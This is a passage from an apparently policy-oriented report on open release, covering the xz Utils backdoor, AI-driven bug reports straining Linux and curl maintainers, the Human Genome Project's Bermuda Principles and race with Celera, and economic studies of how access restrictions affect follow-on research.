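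In February 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan published a version of xz Utils with a hidden backdoor. Many Linux systems include xz Utils, a set of tools for compressing files, which Lasse Collin maintained without pay. Jia Tan had been sending him useful changes since 2021. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to share control, which he did. On some systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the usual program for remote logins. The attacker disguised most of the code as test files and put the step that activated it only in the release package, so someone who read all the code in the project's public repository would not have found that step.

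Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was testing something else when he noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first bad release. Linux distributors went back to older versions of xz within days. The backdoor had reached test versions and a few fast-moving editions of Linux, but hardly any of the systems that companies use on their servers. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

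### Do many readers find every bug?

Eric Raymond, a co-founder of the Open Source Initiative, argued in the late 1990s that if enough people work on a program, somebody will quickly find and understand almost every bug. Linux should be a favourable test because it has more developers than almost any other project. Its programmers label a bug fix with the earlier change that caused the bug. In one release from 2024, LWN counted 2,732 of these labels, and only 533 referred to changes made since the previous release. The other 80 percent were for bugs that had already reached users. By autumn 2025, according to LWN, developers had made 657 fixes to code that was already in the kernel in April 2005, when its current change records begin.

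Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. In the February 2026 release of Linux, 56 percent of the changes carried a label naming a reviewer. Maintainers usually look at the rest before accepting them, but a single reviewer can overlook the author's mistake, as happened with Heartbleed.

These figures refute the claim that many readers will find every bug, or find it soon. They don't show that closed software is safer, because outsiders can't count its hidden flaws in the same way. Freund could trace a half-second delay to its cause because he had access to the code. The weights of an AI model would help someone in his position much less.

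### AI-written code and AI-found flaws in 2025 and 2026

AI tools have made it easy to look for bugs, and maintainers now receive more reports than they can easily handle. At first, many of the reports were worthless. Curl's developers spent hours checking AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist, and in early 2026 they stopped paying rewards for security reports. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg hoped that this would remove the incentive to send junk and that the best researchers would still report flaws.

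Within months the reports had improved, but there were even more of them. The project received 181 in 2025 and 87 by April 2026, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The Finnish trade publication ETN's *Avoimen koodin kehittäjillä uusi ongelma* reports that 15 to 16 percent of the reports described confirmed vulnerabilities and about a third described other real bugs. Users benefit when developers fix these flaws, but somebody has to investigate every report, including the half that describe no real bug.

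Linux developers have a similar problem. In May 2026 Torvalds called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools. He asked them to send fixes with their reports. Many have, and the number of changes has risen quickly, as Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* shows.

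| Linux version (2026) | Changes accepted in the merge window |
|---|---|
| 7.0 | 12,468 |
| 7.1 | 13,963 |
| 7.2 | 14,395 |
| 7.3 | 16,267 |
| 7.4 | 19,671 |

AI is probably the main cause of the 58 percent increase. But according to Linux Magazine's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI*, Torvalds also suspects that some developers rushed to get their work into version 7.4 because they expected it to receive long-term support. The number of contributors has also grown. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* reports 3,021 developers for version 7.3, including 807 newcomers, more than twice as many as in February.

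Reviewers have struggled to keep up. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, said his team was "completely overwhelmed", according to Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*. He estimated that between a third and half of the changes waiting for the next release were low-priority work prompted by AI. His team uses several AI models to help with reviews but finds their help limited. Phoronix's *Linux Networking Diverts 50+ Fixes To Next Kernel* reported that in October the networking maintainers postponed more than 50 fixes to the following release. Torvalds is more cheerful about the volume of changes. He prefers to get them early in the cycle, although people often have to rewrite AI-suggested patches, according to It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*.

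The Linux kernel project allows AI-written code if a person reviews it, takes responsibility for it and names the tool in an "Assisted-by" label (CNX Software, *Linux 7.0 Release*, 2026). About 5 percent of the changes in version 7.2 had the label, according to an LWN count cited by OMG! Ubuntu (2026). The true share could be higher, since the count relies on contributors to declare what they used. It also leaves out fixes that people wrote themselves for bugs they found with AI.

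The burden extends beyond Linux and curl. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey which found that large projects receive the most low-quality AI contributions and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. One remedy is to check AI findings before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft, which had staff to do the checking, reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. Stenberg wants the companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but many projects still have no reliable funding for upkeep, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

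Other projects have begun to limit who can contribute. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, now lets maintainers restrict proposed changes to people they have already approved. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that this reduces the number of proposed changes but would not have stopped the xz attacker, who already had the maintainer's trust. It could also eventually leave projects with fewer reviewers. Corbet found that about a third of the 5,424 people who first contributed to Linux between 2019 and 2022 went on to work on at least four releases, and all of them started as outsiders.

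## The Human Genome Project, 1990 to 2003: daily data release and the race with Celera

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Like Linux, it combined the work of many groups into one shared product, but it had a deadline, a defined end and a few large funders who could set conditions. The best-known condition was pre-publication release, in which scientists make data public as they produce them, before publishing a paper. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics started a rival effort and planned to sell access to its results.

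### What the project produced and who did the work

NIH and the Department of Energy ran the American part of the project. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid for most of the British part. Laboratories in Germany, France and Japan also took part, and China joined in 1999. NIH and the Wellcome Trust together funded about 90 percent of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history based on interviews, private notes and meeting transcripts.

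At the start, officials told Congress that the project would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. It finished two and a half years early, in April 2003, for $2.7 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. That sum covers only American public money, and it paid for maps, better machines, the genomes of other species and research on ethics as well as the human sequence.

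NHGRI, the NIH institute that led the work, reports that the finished sequence covered about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes, with 99.99 percent accuracy. It covered a little over 90 percent of the whole genome because the technology of the time could not read the rest, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. Another group of scientists filled nearly all the remaining gaps in 2022.

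Sequencing machines could read only several hundred letters of DNA at a time. To keep track of where each fragment belonged, the laboratories first made a map. They cut human DNA into long pieces, copied each piece inside bacteria and worked out the order of the pieces along the chromosomes. A sequencing centre then took one piece, broke copies of it into small fragments and read those. A computer joined overlapping fragments into longer stretches called contigs. Finally, staff closed the gaps and corrected errors, which took the longest.

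The map let centres in different countries work on different regions. Each centre used a public website to list the regions it planned to sequence. Under the 1997 rules, which appear in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, a claim lasted at most a year and had to cover at least a million letters. A centre could claim about three times as much as it had released the year before, which kept centres from reserving regions they could not finish.

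In 1999 the project's leaders concentrated the work in five centres: the Sanger Centre near Cambridge in England, Washington University in St. Louis, the Whitehead Institute at MIT, Baylor College of Medicine in Texas and the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute.

### From worm research to the Bermuda meeting

Daily release came from research on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. John Sulston, a biologist in Cambridge, decided in 1983 to map its genome. His laboratory could put the pieces of DNA in order, but it needed other worm researchers to help work out which genes lay on which pieces, so sharing the unfinished map was a good way to improve it. Computer networks were so slow that Sulston often sent copies on magnetic tape. Robert Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis became his main partner. Worm researchers also gave up little by sharing, since worm genes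 had no obvious commercial value.

In 1989 James Watson, who ran NIH's genome programme, saw the nearly complete worm map taped to a wall at a conference. He decided the human project should adopt the worm researchers' methods. But the first formal rule was much looser than their practice. From 1992, NIH and the Department of Energy gave laboratories six months to release their data, which left time to check for errors and apply for patents.

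Sulston and Waterston released finished sequence as soon as it was ready, but at first they held back unfinished sequence because it contained too many errors. Better software changed their minds. A program called phred gave every letter a quality score:

Q = −10 log₁₀ P

A score of 20 means an estimated one chance in 100 that the letter is wrong, and a score of 40 means one in 10,000. The program phrap joined the fragments more reliably than before. In late 1994 the two laboratories began posting unfinished sequence on their own sites, usually within days, because the public databases did not yet accept it.

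In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust invited about 50 scientists and officials to a hotel in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome, 99 percent of which was still unsequenced. Sulston and Waterston proposed that everyone adopt their practice of releasing data nightly. Most participants favoured early release but disagreed about how early. Groups mapping the mouse and human genomes had just cut their release delay from 90 days to 30, and some participants preferred a similar rule. One warned that nightly release would show everyone whatever had gone wrong in the previous two weeks.

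In the final session Sulston wrote a draft on a whiteboard. The published version, known as the Bermuda Principles, made four main requests of large centres with public or charitable funding:

- Put all human sequence in the public domain.
- Release assembled stretches as soon as possible. In some centres, those longer than 1,000 letters would go out automatically every day.
- Send finished sequence to the public databases immediately.
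- Announce in advance which regions the centre intends to sequence.

### Coordination, quality and patents

Sulston and Waterston defended daily release mainly on practical grounds. A centre that could see what others had done would not waste money on the same region. Outsiders could start looking for genes at once, and the large centres could not exploit the data before everyone else. Public data also exposed slow or careless work, which Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Joint Genome Institute, later called "punishment by public humiliation". In 1997 the centres agreed to test one another. Two centres would each reassemble a third centre's raw data and compare the result with the sequence the third had submitted.

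Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist, boycotted the Bermuda meeting. He favoured open data and did not want to patent sequences, but he thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check that its machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of a non-profit sequencing institute in Maryland, argued in *Science* that nightly release might suit some large centres but should not be required of every laboratory.

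The other reason for releasing data quickly was to prevent patents. In 1991 Venter and Adams, then at NIH, sequenced short fragments of hundreds of human genes, and NIH applied to patent them without knowing what most of the genes did. The patent office rejected the first applications, and NIH dropped the effort in 1994, but several companies were filing similar claims. An inventor can patent only something new, so putting a sequence online prevents anyone else from claiming the bare sequence later.

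Some companies also wanted protection from gene patents. In 1994 the drug maker Merck announced that it would pay for Waterston's laboratory to sequence gene fragments and put the sequences in GenBank within 48 hours. Rivals' patents on poorly understood genes could have blocked Merck's research. Like Intel with Linux, Merck gained from making something free that its own products depended on.

The Bermuda group did not oppose all gene patents. American law gave inventors a year after publication to apply, so a scientist who worked out what a gene did could still seek a patent on a test or drug based on it. Most other countries had no such grace period, so daily release could prevent patents there even on real discoveries. This difference explains much of the trouble that followed in Europe and Japan.

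### What the laboratories actually did

Sulston and Waterston were already posting data before the 1996 Bermuda meeting. Under the published principles, only "some centres" were expected to release data daily. Popular accounts simplify this history. According to yourgenome's *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?*, scientists saw the need for an agreement after Myriad Genetics decided to patent the breast cancer gene *BRCA2*, and in 1996 they agreed to make all new information free within 24 hours. The dispute over *BRCA2* did strengthen Sulston's resolve, and participants discussed it in Bermuda.

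In practice, some centres also released data less often than daily. A month before the meeting, the Sanger Centre was updating its public files weekly and St. Louis nightly. In 1997 some centres were releasing data only once a quarter. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was partly an aspiration, and that release before publication mattered more than the exact interval. They also question whether the agreement was unanimous, as reported. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one part of his notes and "I think we agreed" in another.

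Few people at the meeting had the authority to commit their funders. The principles gained force when the Wellcome Trust and NIH made them conditions of their sequencing grants in 1996. NIH could not simply ban patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let grantees own inventions made with federal money. Instead, NIH told grantees that raw sequence was inappropriate for patenting and that it would monitor their patent filings. The Department of Energy was complying by early 1998, when the project's rules on daily release were formally in place.

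Germany's research ministry had made a conflicting promise to eight drug and chemical companies. German scientists could keep new data confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had three months of privileged access before public release. In March 1997 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy, Aristides Patrinos, wrote to the ministry that a country with such restrictions was not, in effect, taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, a leader of the German sequencing work, threatened to refuse a grant of about $12 million unless he could publish immediately. By the 1998 Bermuda meeting the ministry had exempted its human sequencing laboratories. Its other genome laboratories stayed under the old policy until 2004, and the ministry later said it could not trace any patents to the companies' early access.

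In Japan, a government agency collected and checked finished sequence before releasing it, which could delay publication by up to six months. The Americans and the Wellcome Trust sent a stern letter in March 1998. A new Japanese programme began to follow the principles that October, but under an unwritten understanding that did not change the official policy. The French national centre released its own human sequence daily but could not promise daily release for its collaborations with other laboratories. China's funders had to accept daily release before the country could join.

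The German case is good evidence that funders' leverage mattered, because the scientists stayed the same while the rule changed. Rosenthal already wanted to publish immediately, but his laboratory could not fully follow the principles until the ministry relented. The ministry wanted to keep German scientists in the project and knew NIH and the Wellcome Trust could sequence the whole genome without them.

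### Celera's method and its use of public data

In May 1998 Venter announced that he would lead a new company, later named Celera, and sequence the human genome within three years. His partner was the maker of a new sequencing machine that could run day and night. Venter planned to release data every three months, sell subscriptions to a fuller database and patent a limited number of important genes.

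Celera skipped the map. In a whole-genome shotgun, scientists break many copies of the entire genome into random fragments, read them and rely on a computer to join the overlaps. The public project had considered the method and rejected it, mainly because its leaders expected gaps and errors. How many gaps to expect from chance alone depends on the coverage, c, the average number of times that the fragments cover each letter:

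c = N × L / G

share of the genome missed ≈ e^(−c)

N is the number of fragments, L is their average length, and G is the length of the genome. Celera read about 27 million fragments averaging 543 letters. For a genome of 2.9 billion letters, this gives a coverage of about 5.1, so random sampling alone would miss about 0.6 percent of the genome, or 18 million letters.

Celera then downloaded the public project's sequence, cut it into 550-letter pieces and added them to its own data. This raised the coverage to about 8 and reduced the expected loss to about 0.03 percent, or one million letters. The real genome is harder to assemble than the formula implies, because about half of it is repeated sequences and a computer cannot always tell which copy a fragment came from. Scientists on the public side later argued that Celera's result had also incorporated much of the public project's map through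 the downloaded pieces. Celera's scientists disputed this, and the two sides exchanged papers about it until 2003.

The public project could not use Celera's data in return. Celera never made the quarterly releases it had promised. When *Science* published Celera's paper, the editors let the company host the data on its own website. Academic researchers could consult it there for free, but most users who wanted more than a million letters needed an expensive subscription. The economist Heidi Williams later found that these restrictions reduced follow-up research.

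Fears that Celera would patent much of the genome proved exaggerated. Venter received only 15 patents attributable to human genome sequencing, most of them from work he did before Celera existed. In March 2000, President Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair endorsed the rapid release of raw human sequence. Investors mistook this for an attack on all gene patents, and biotechnology shares fell sharply.

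### Did the race help?

The public project changed its plans within months of Celera's announcement. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, and the project's leaders moved the target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003. They also set a goal of a rough draft by 2001 and bought the same new machines as Celera. The draft was ready in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. Patrinos negotiated a truce, and Collins and Venter announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June.

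The public project published its draft genome in *Nature* on 15 February 2001, and Celera published its own in *Science* a day later. *The Human Genome Consortium paper* (Weitzman, 2001) reported that 20 groups produced the public draft, which covered 94 percent of the genome.

Venter had long complained that the public effort was too fragmented, and its leaders concentrated the work in five centres only after he became a competitor. People who credit the race can point to this timing. Researchers also got a free, usable draft sooner.

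Others see a good deal of waste. Two teams paid to sequence the same genome, and the public centres put effort into a draft that they then spent nearly three more years finishing. There was also a serious political risk, because some critics called for an end to federal funding. If Congress had agreed, scientists might have been left with only a subscription database, or with nothing if Celera had failed. Collins raised this risk at a congressional hearing in June 1998, reminding members that Celera's promise to release data was not binding and that its shareholders might change their minds.

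The race probably brought the draft forward, but nobody can say by how much. The new machines arrived at the same time as Celera, and the public centres would surely have bought some anyway. Sulston and Waterston had also argued in 1995 that existing methods, with small improvements, could finish the genome before 2005.

Competition had a clearer effect on support for the Bermuda Principles. Before 1998, many of the project's own scientists had doubts about daily release. Once the project had to justify its budget against a cheaper private rival, its leaders presented free daily data as a main reason to keep funding the project. Even Olson, who had stayed away from Bermuda, testified about the weaknesses of Celera's method. Waterston later doubted that the principles would have had the same impact without Celera.

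### The Fort Lauderdale agreement and personal genomes

Under daily release, a centre could spend years sequencing a chromosome and then see someone else publish the first analysis of it. Hill and Stein's surveys show that scientists working on protein structures fear this a great deal, even if it harms them less than they expect. In 2000 NHGRI tried to divide the credit by letting the producers of a sequence keep the right to publish the first assembly and broad analysis, while others were free to publish on particular genes. At a conference the following year, researchers still argued about whether anyone could reserve an analysis they had not yet done.

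The Wellcome Trust held a meeting on the problem in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003. The participants defined "community resource projects" as those whose main purpose is to supply data or materials for other scientists to use. They made producers responsible for releasing data quickly and without restrictions. Users were to cite the producers and respect their interest in publishing the first analysis of the whole dataset, and funders were to pay for databases and support early release.

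No one could enforce this understanding. A journal editor might refuse a paper that broke it, but the data were in the public domain and the user had signed nothing. The Fort Lauderdale group relied on scientists' concern for their reputations, which probably works best in a field small enough for people to know one another. GISAID later wrote a similar exchange into a contract.

The agreement also dropped the insistence on daily release and asked for rapid release before publication. Later meetings in Amsterdam and Toronto extended this idea to other kinds of biological data.

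Daily release could not extend to all genomic data. The public project's reference sequence combined DNA from several anonymous volunteers and came without their medical records. Researchers who study disease need thousands of individual genomes linked to such records, and a genome can identify the person it came from. Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones (2017), in *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons*, observe that the project's open philosophy has survived but that unrestricted daily release has had to adapt.

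NIH opened a database with controlled access for such studies in the mid-2000s. At first it published summary figures openly, such as how common each genetic variant was among the patients in a study. In 2008 geneticists showed that anyone who already had a person's genetic data could use those figures to work out whether that person had taken part, and so perhaps whether they had the disease. NIH promptly removed the figures from public view. The repositories that NIH closed to institutions in China and five other countries in 2025 grew out of this system.

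### Why the project could stay open

The project had a finite goal. Everyone knew roughly how much of the genome remained to be sequenced, so the work could be divided by region and funders could see which centres were falling behind. Scientists were asked to give up an advantage for only a few years and on one genome. Frontier AI development has no comparable endpoint, and each new model affects what a company can earn from the next.

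The output was also easy to check. Another centre could reassemble the same raw data and count the differences, and the project had an agreed limit of one error in 10,000 letters. Olson's objection weakened over time because users could see how reliable each stretch was and the centres kept replacing rough sequence with better versions. Users of an AI model can't judge how far to trust it from a single error rate.

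Open data sharing began as a practice among worm researchers and became a rule for laboratories in six countries, mainly because funding was concentrated. Two organisations paid for nearly all the human sequencing, and both wanted the data to be open, so they could make openness a condition of taking part. They had no power over Celera, which raised its own money and kept control of its data. Most frontier AI developers are in Celera's position, and their budgets are far larger than that of the entire Human Genome Project.

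Those three features help explain why scientists released the data, but not why the release was safe. The 1918 influenza genome was also finite, easy to check and publicly funded, yet critics called its publication reckless. The human reference sequence caused no such alarm because it was of very little use to an attacker.

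## What later studies measured: the effect of access on research

From 2001 to 2003, scientists could use most known human genes freely, but could use some only on Celera's terms. Economists have used this difference to measure how restrictions affect later research. Other accidents of policy and timing have let them study gene patents, engineered mice and stored cell lines. Easier access usually led to more research or brought in new researchers, but gene patents had surprisingly little effect.

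### Comparing changes instead of levels

A simple comparison of open and restricted materials can misstate the effect of access. Scientists may cite an open cell line more often because it was better to begin with, a problem economists call selection. Following one material before and after it becomes free doesn't work well either, because other things change over time. Most papers, for instance, attract fewer citations as they age.

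A method called difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Suppose a company drops its restrictions on one kind of laboratory mouse, while nothing changes for another. The invented numbers below are average yearly citations to the papers that first described each kind.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mice | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Unaffected mice | 10 | 7 | −3 |

effect = (9 − 8) − (7 − 10) = 4

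The method gives an effect of four citations. Papers on the affected mice rose from eight citations to nine, but without the change they would probably have lost three, like the others, and fallen to five. Looking only at the affected mice would show a gain of one citation, and comparing the two kinds only after the change would show a gap of two.

This reasoning assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check earlier years, and if the groups moved together then, the assumption is more believable, though not proven. The change in access must also have a cause unrelated to interest in the mice. If the company lifted its restrictions because interest was already growing, researchers would wrongly credit free access with that growth.

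### What happened to Celera's genes

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared the genes that Celera controlled with other genes. Academics could consult Celera's data for free, but every user had to agree not to pass the data on or use them commercially. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though it was public knowledge that the Human Genome Project would release the same genes by 2003. A company that wanted to sell a product based on the data also had to negotiate a licence.

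Of the 27,882 genes in the study, 1,682 were at first available only from Celera. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, so Celera's terms mattered for two years at most. Williams compared the 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 others sequenced in 2001, the year Celera published its draft.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Reduction after adjustment |
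|---|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 12–15% |
| At least a tentative link to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% | 28–35% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17–21% |
| Use in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22–23% |

Williams calculates that if Celera's genes had attracted as much research and test development as the others, scientists would have published about 1,400 more papers on them by 2009, and laboratories would have offered about 40 more tests.

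Part of the gap comes from differences between the genes themselves, not from Celera's terms. The public project had first targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. Scientists had already written fewer papers about them between 1970 and 2000.

Williams therefore adjusted for the number of papers on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000. In a second version, she also adjusted for the gene's position in the genome, since scientists may have sequenced gene-rich regions first. Her headline result, a reduction of about 20 to 30 percent, is a rounded summary of these two versions. The last column of the table divides her estimates by the averages for all genes, giving reductions of 12 to 35 percent, with publications at the low end.

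### Following the same genes over time

Counting old papers can't capture everything that makes a gene promising, so Williams ran two further checks. One compares each gene under Celera's terms with the same gene after they ended, using the other genes to account for the general trend. Under Celera's terms, a gene had 0.11 fewer publications a year, a drop equal to 45 percent of the average. It was also 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known link to a trait, or 22 percent of the average. The effect on publications is larger than in the adjusted comparison, while the effect on links is somewhat smaller.

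Publications rose in the first year after a gene became free and stayed higher. If researchers had merely held back finished papers until the terms expired, publications should have surged briefly and then declined.

The other check looks only at genes that Celera once controlled, comparing those that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene would fall into, so the extra year was close to random. Annual publications on the two groups soon converged, but scientists still knew of fewer links for the genes freed in 2003, and this gap lasted until the data ended in 2009. This pattern fits the idea that an extra year of restriction delays knowledge of a gene by a year and that research never catches up. In several years the gap was small enough to be due to chance, so this check would not be convincing on its own.

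It is less obvious why academics avoided genes they could study for free. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the ban on redistributing the data stopped her from showing it to her own graduate students. Companies had to explain their idea to Celera to negotiate a licence, and worried that Celera, which was developing its own products, would copy it. Arrow had described the same difficulty for anyone who tries to sell information.

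The total loss to science may be smaller than these figures suggest, because some researchers who avoided Celera's genes probably worked on other genes instead. Williams could not tell how much of the missing research had shifted to them.

She also does not judge whether Celera's entry was good overall. If competition from Celera led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner, the benefit could outweigh the damage to research on 6 percent of the genes. She compares what happened with a world in which Celera did the same sequencing but its genes were free from the start. A government might have achieved that by paying Celera a lump sum for its rights.

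### Gene patents and the importance of disclosure

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had no important effect on average. One would expect patents to do more harm than the contract terms did, since patents can last about twenty years and the terms lasted two.

Companies applied for patents on the most promising genes, which scientists were already publishing more about before anyone patented them. A direct comparison would therefore make patents look helpful, because about 14 percent of patented genes appear in a diagnostic test, compared with 6 percent of the rest.

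Sampat and Williams avoided this problem by looking only at genes that somebody had tried to patent. In applications filed from late November 2000, 4,858 genes appeared in at least one successful application and 10,666 only in unsuccessful ones. Researchers gave both groups about the same attention before 2001 and afterwards. The main estimates rule out a change of more than 2 percent in publications or clinical trials, in either direction. The estimate for diagnostic tests is less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 17 percent.

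Their second method relied on differences between patent examiners. Each specialised unit of the patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random, and some examiners approve far more than others. An application was about 9 percentage points more likely to succeed if its examiner's approval rate was 10 points higher. Sampat and Williams could therefore compare similar genes that differed mainly in how lenient their examiners were. Again they found only small effects on publications and trials, and could rule out falls of more than 9 percent. The method is much less informative about diagnostic tests, where it can't exclude a fall of 42 percent.

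Both studies can be right because patents and Celera's contracts affected access to the data differently. Patent applicants have to disclose their inventions, and American rules required them to provide the exact DNA sequence in a standard format. During the years Sampat and Williams studied, GenBank and similar databases included the sequences from all these applications, whether or not the patent office approved them. Any scientist could find a patented gene there and study it. Celera's ban on passing on its data kept its sequences out of those databases.

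This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly. The patents may also have been too narrow to affect most research, or companies may have agreed on licences without much trouble. In one case, the drug maker Bristol Myers reportedly gave up research on more than fifty cancer-related proteins because of other companies' gene patents. It then licensed a method that let it use such proteins without infringing the patents. Courts have ruled on very few gene patents, so nobody knows exactly how much they covered.

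In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down some of Myriad Genetics' patents on breast cancer genes, partly because it feared that such patents would hold back research. Sampat and Williams point out that a company without a patent won't necessarily give its discovery away. Celera, for example, turned to restrictive contracts after the patent office refused most of its applications.

Shared databases and AI models involve a similar choice. GISAID bars users from passing on its virus sequences, a restriction closer to Celera's contract than to a patent. An AI developer could reserve commercial use for itself but let scientists download a model, publish everything they find and share their modified versions. The gene studies suggest that such terms would reduce research less than a ban on redistribution. But these are only two studies of one kind of data, and patents on other inventions often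 disclose much less.

### Cheaper access to engineered mice

Academic researchers had long complained about the chemical company DuPont, which controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice. The Onco method makes mice prone to cancer by inserting genes, and the Cre-lox method switches off genes in chosen tissues. DuPont's licence required annual reports on a laboratory's progress, limited informal sharing of mice and gave the company a share of revenue from any commercial product. Few institutions signed it, and some researchers risked a lawsuit by using the mice without a licence.

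NIH negotiated easier terms with DuPont for Cre-lox mice in 1998 and Onco mice in 1999. A one-page form replaced the old licence, and academics could get the mice from the non-profit Jackson Laboratory for a small fee. Nothing changed for mice made with a third method, called knock-out. The University of Utah had patented it but never enforced the patent.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues used these agreements as a natural experiment in *Of Mice and Academics* (2016). They linked 2,171 mice to the articles that first described them, then followed the later papers that cited each article (American Economic Association, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?*, 2016). The agreements covered about a tenth of the mice. The researchers used the method from the worked example, with knock-out mice and naturally occurring mutants as the unaffected group.

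After the agreements, most of the additional citations to the Cre-lox and Onco mouse articles came from researchers who had not cited them before. The new papers also had more keywords that nobody had previously connected with that mouse. New keywords typically become rarer as an article ages and later papers cover the same topics, but they became more common again for the affected articles.

High fees discourage speculative work in particular. Suppose two laboratories each hope for a result worth $100,000, and the licence costs $20,000. The one with a 90 percent chance of success expects $90,000 and will pay. The one with a 10 percent chance expects $10,000 and won't, but it would if the fee fell to $1,000. Lower fees therefore most help the experiments least likely to work, a few of which may open up a new field. Nelson had argued for open basic research on similar grounds.

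Differences between the two kinds of mice also support this account. In a 2009 version of the study, Murray and colleagues reported that citations to Cre-lox mice rose in basic research journals, while citations to Onco mice rose in applied journals. Academics had struggled to get Cre-lox mice at all, which made even basic experiments difficult. They could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, but using them for applied work carried a greater legal risk.

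The easier terms did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This result supports openness, since a standard economic model would predict that scientists create less when others can use their work cheaply. But academics made many of these mice for their own research, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a company like DuPont would have paid to develop the underlying methods if it had known it would later have to give academics easy access.

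### Public collections of cells and microbes

Biologists often need the cells or microbes that another laboratory used. Getting them from the original researchers can be slow, and the samples may be mislabelled. HeLa cells, which came from one woman's tumour, contaminated dozens of supposedly different cell lines and cast doubt on years of cancer research. Public collections such as the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) test the samples they receive, store them and send them to other scientists on standard terms.

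In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) tested whether such a collection makes research more influential or simply attracts research that was already important. They used several smaller collections that had moved to the ATCC for reasons unrelated to how much scientists used the material. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, they compared 108 articles whose materials moved with 108 similar articles whose materials did not. Citations to the affected articles rose by 57 to 135 percent, depending on the calculation. The gain was 116 percent for articles in lesser-known journals and 70 percent for those in leading ones, perhaps because readers had more doubts about the lesser-known work and valued a tested sample more.

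These figures do not isolate the effect of access, because the ATCC also checked the material and promised to keep it for decades. Long storage can matter a great deal, as Furman and Stern illustrate with a microbe from the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. It had no practical use when the ATCC received it, but more than fifteen years later Kary Mullis used it in developing a method of copying DNA that won him a Nobel Prize. Posting a dataset or a model online provides access, but does not by itself provide testing or upkeep.

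Supporters of open AI models hope the models will bring in small companies and universities, much as the mouse agreements brought in new researchers. But a biologist could start work with a mouse for a small fee, while the largest downloadable models need expensive chips to run. Free weights for those models might mainly help organisations that are already well equipped.

### Why the same method would miss misuse

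All these studies count useful outputs, such as papers, diagnostic tests and clinical trials, and none measures misuse. This hardly matters for most of the materials, because a cancer-prone mouse or the sequence of an ordinary human gene is of little use to an attacker.

Public access to microbe collections can be dangerous. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) and received them by post. Nobody was hurt, and the United States then tightened its rules on shipping dangerous organisms. Furman and Stern counted citations, so their results would not have reflected an outbreak if he had started one.

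Measuring harm in such a study would not solve the problem, because averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose that one release in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe. A study of 2,171 releases, the same as the number of mice in the study by Murray and colleagues, would have about an 80 percent chance of finding no catastrophes. Readers might wrongly conclude from an accurate report of no observed harm that further releases were safe. Attackers also try to leave no record, whereas scientists publish their successes and cite the materials they used.

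This method is also harder to apply to published model weights, because it requires an unaffected group. Williams could compare genes because Celera's terms applied to only some of them. Once anyone can download a model, every country and every potential attacker can get it at about the same time. Researchers could still measure some of the benefits, for example by comparing papers about a newly opened model with papers about one that stayed closed. But an attacker can use the open model against people who never downloaded it, so researchers measuring harm may have no unaffected group for comparison.

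## AI research from open publication to staged release, 2012 to 2020

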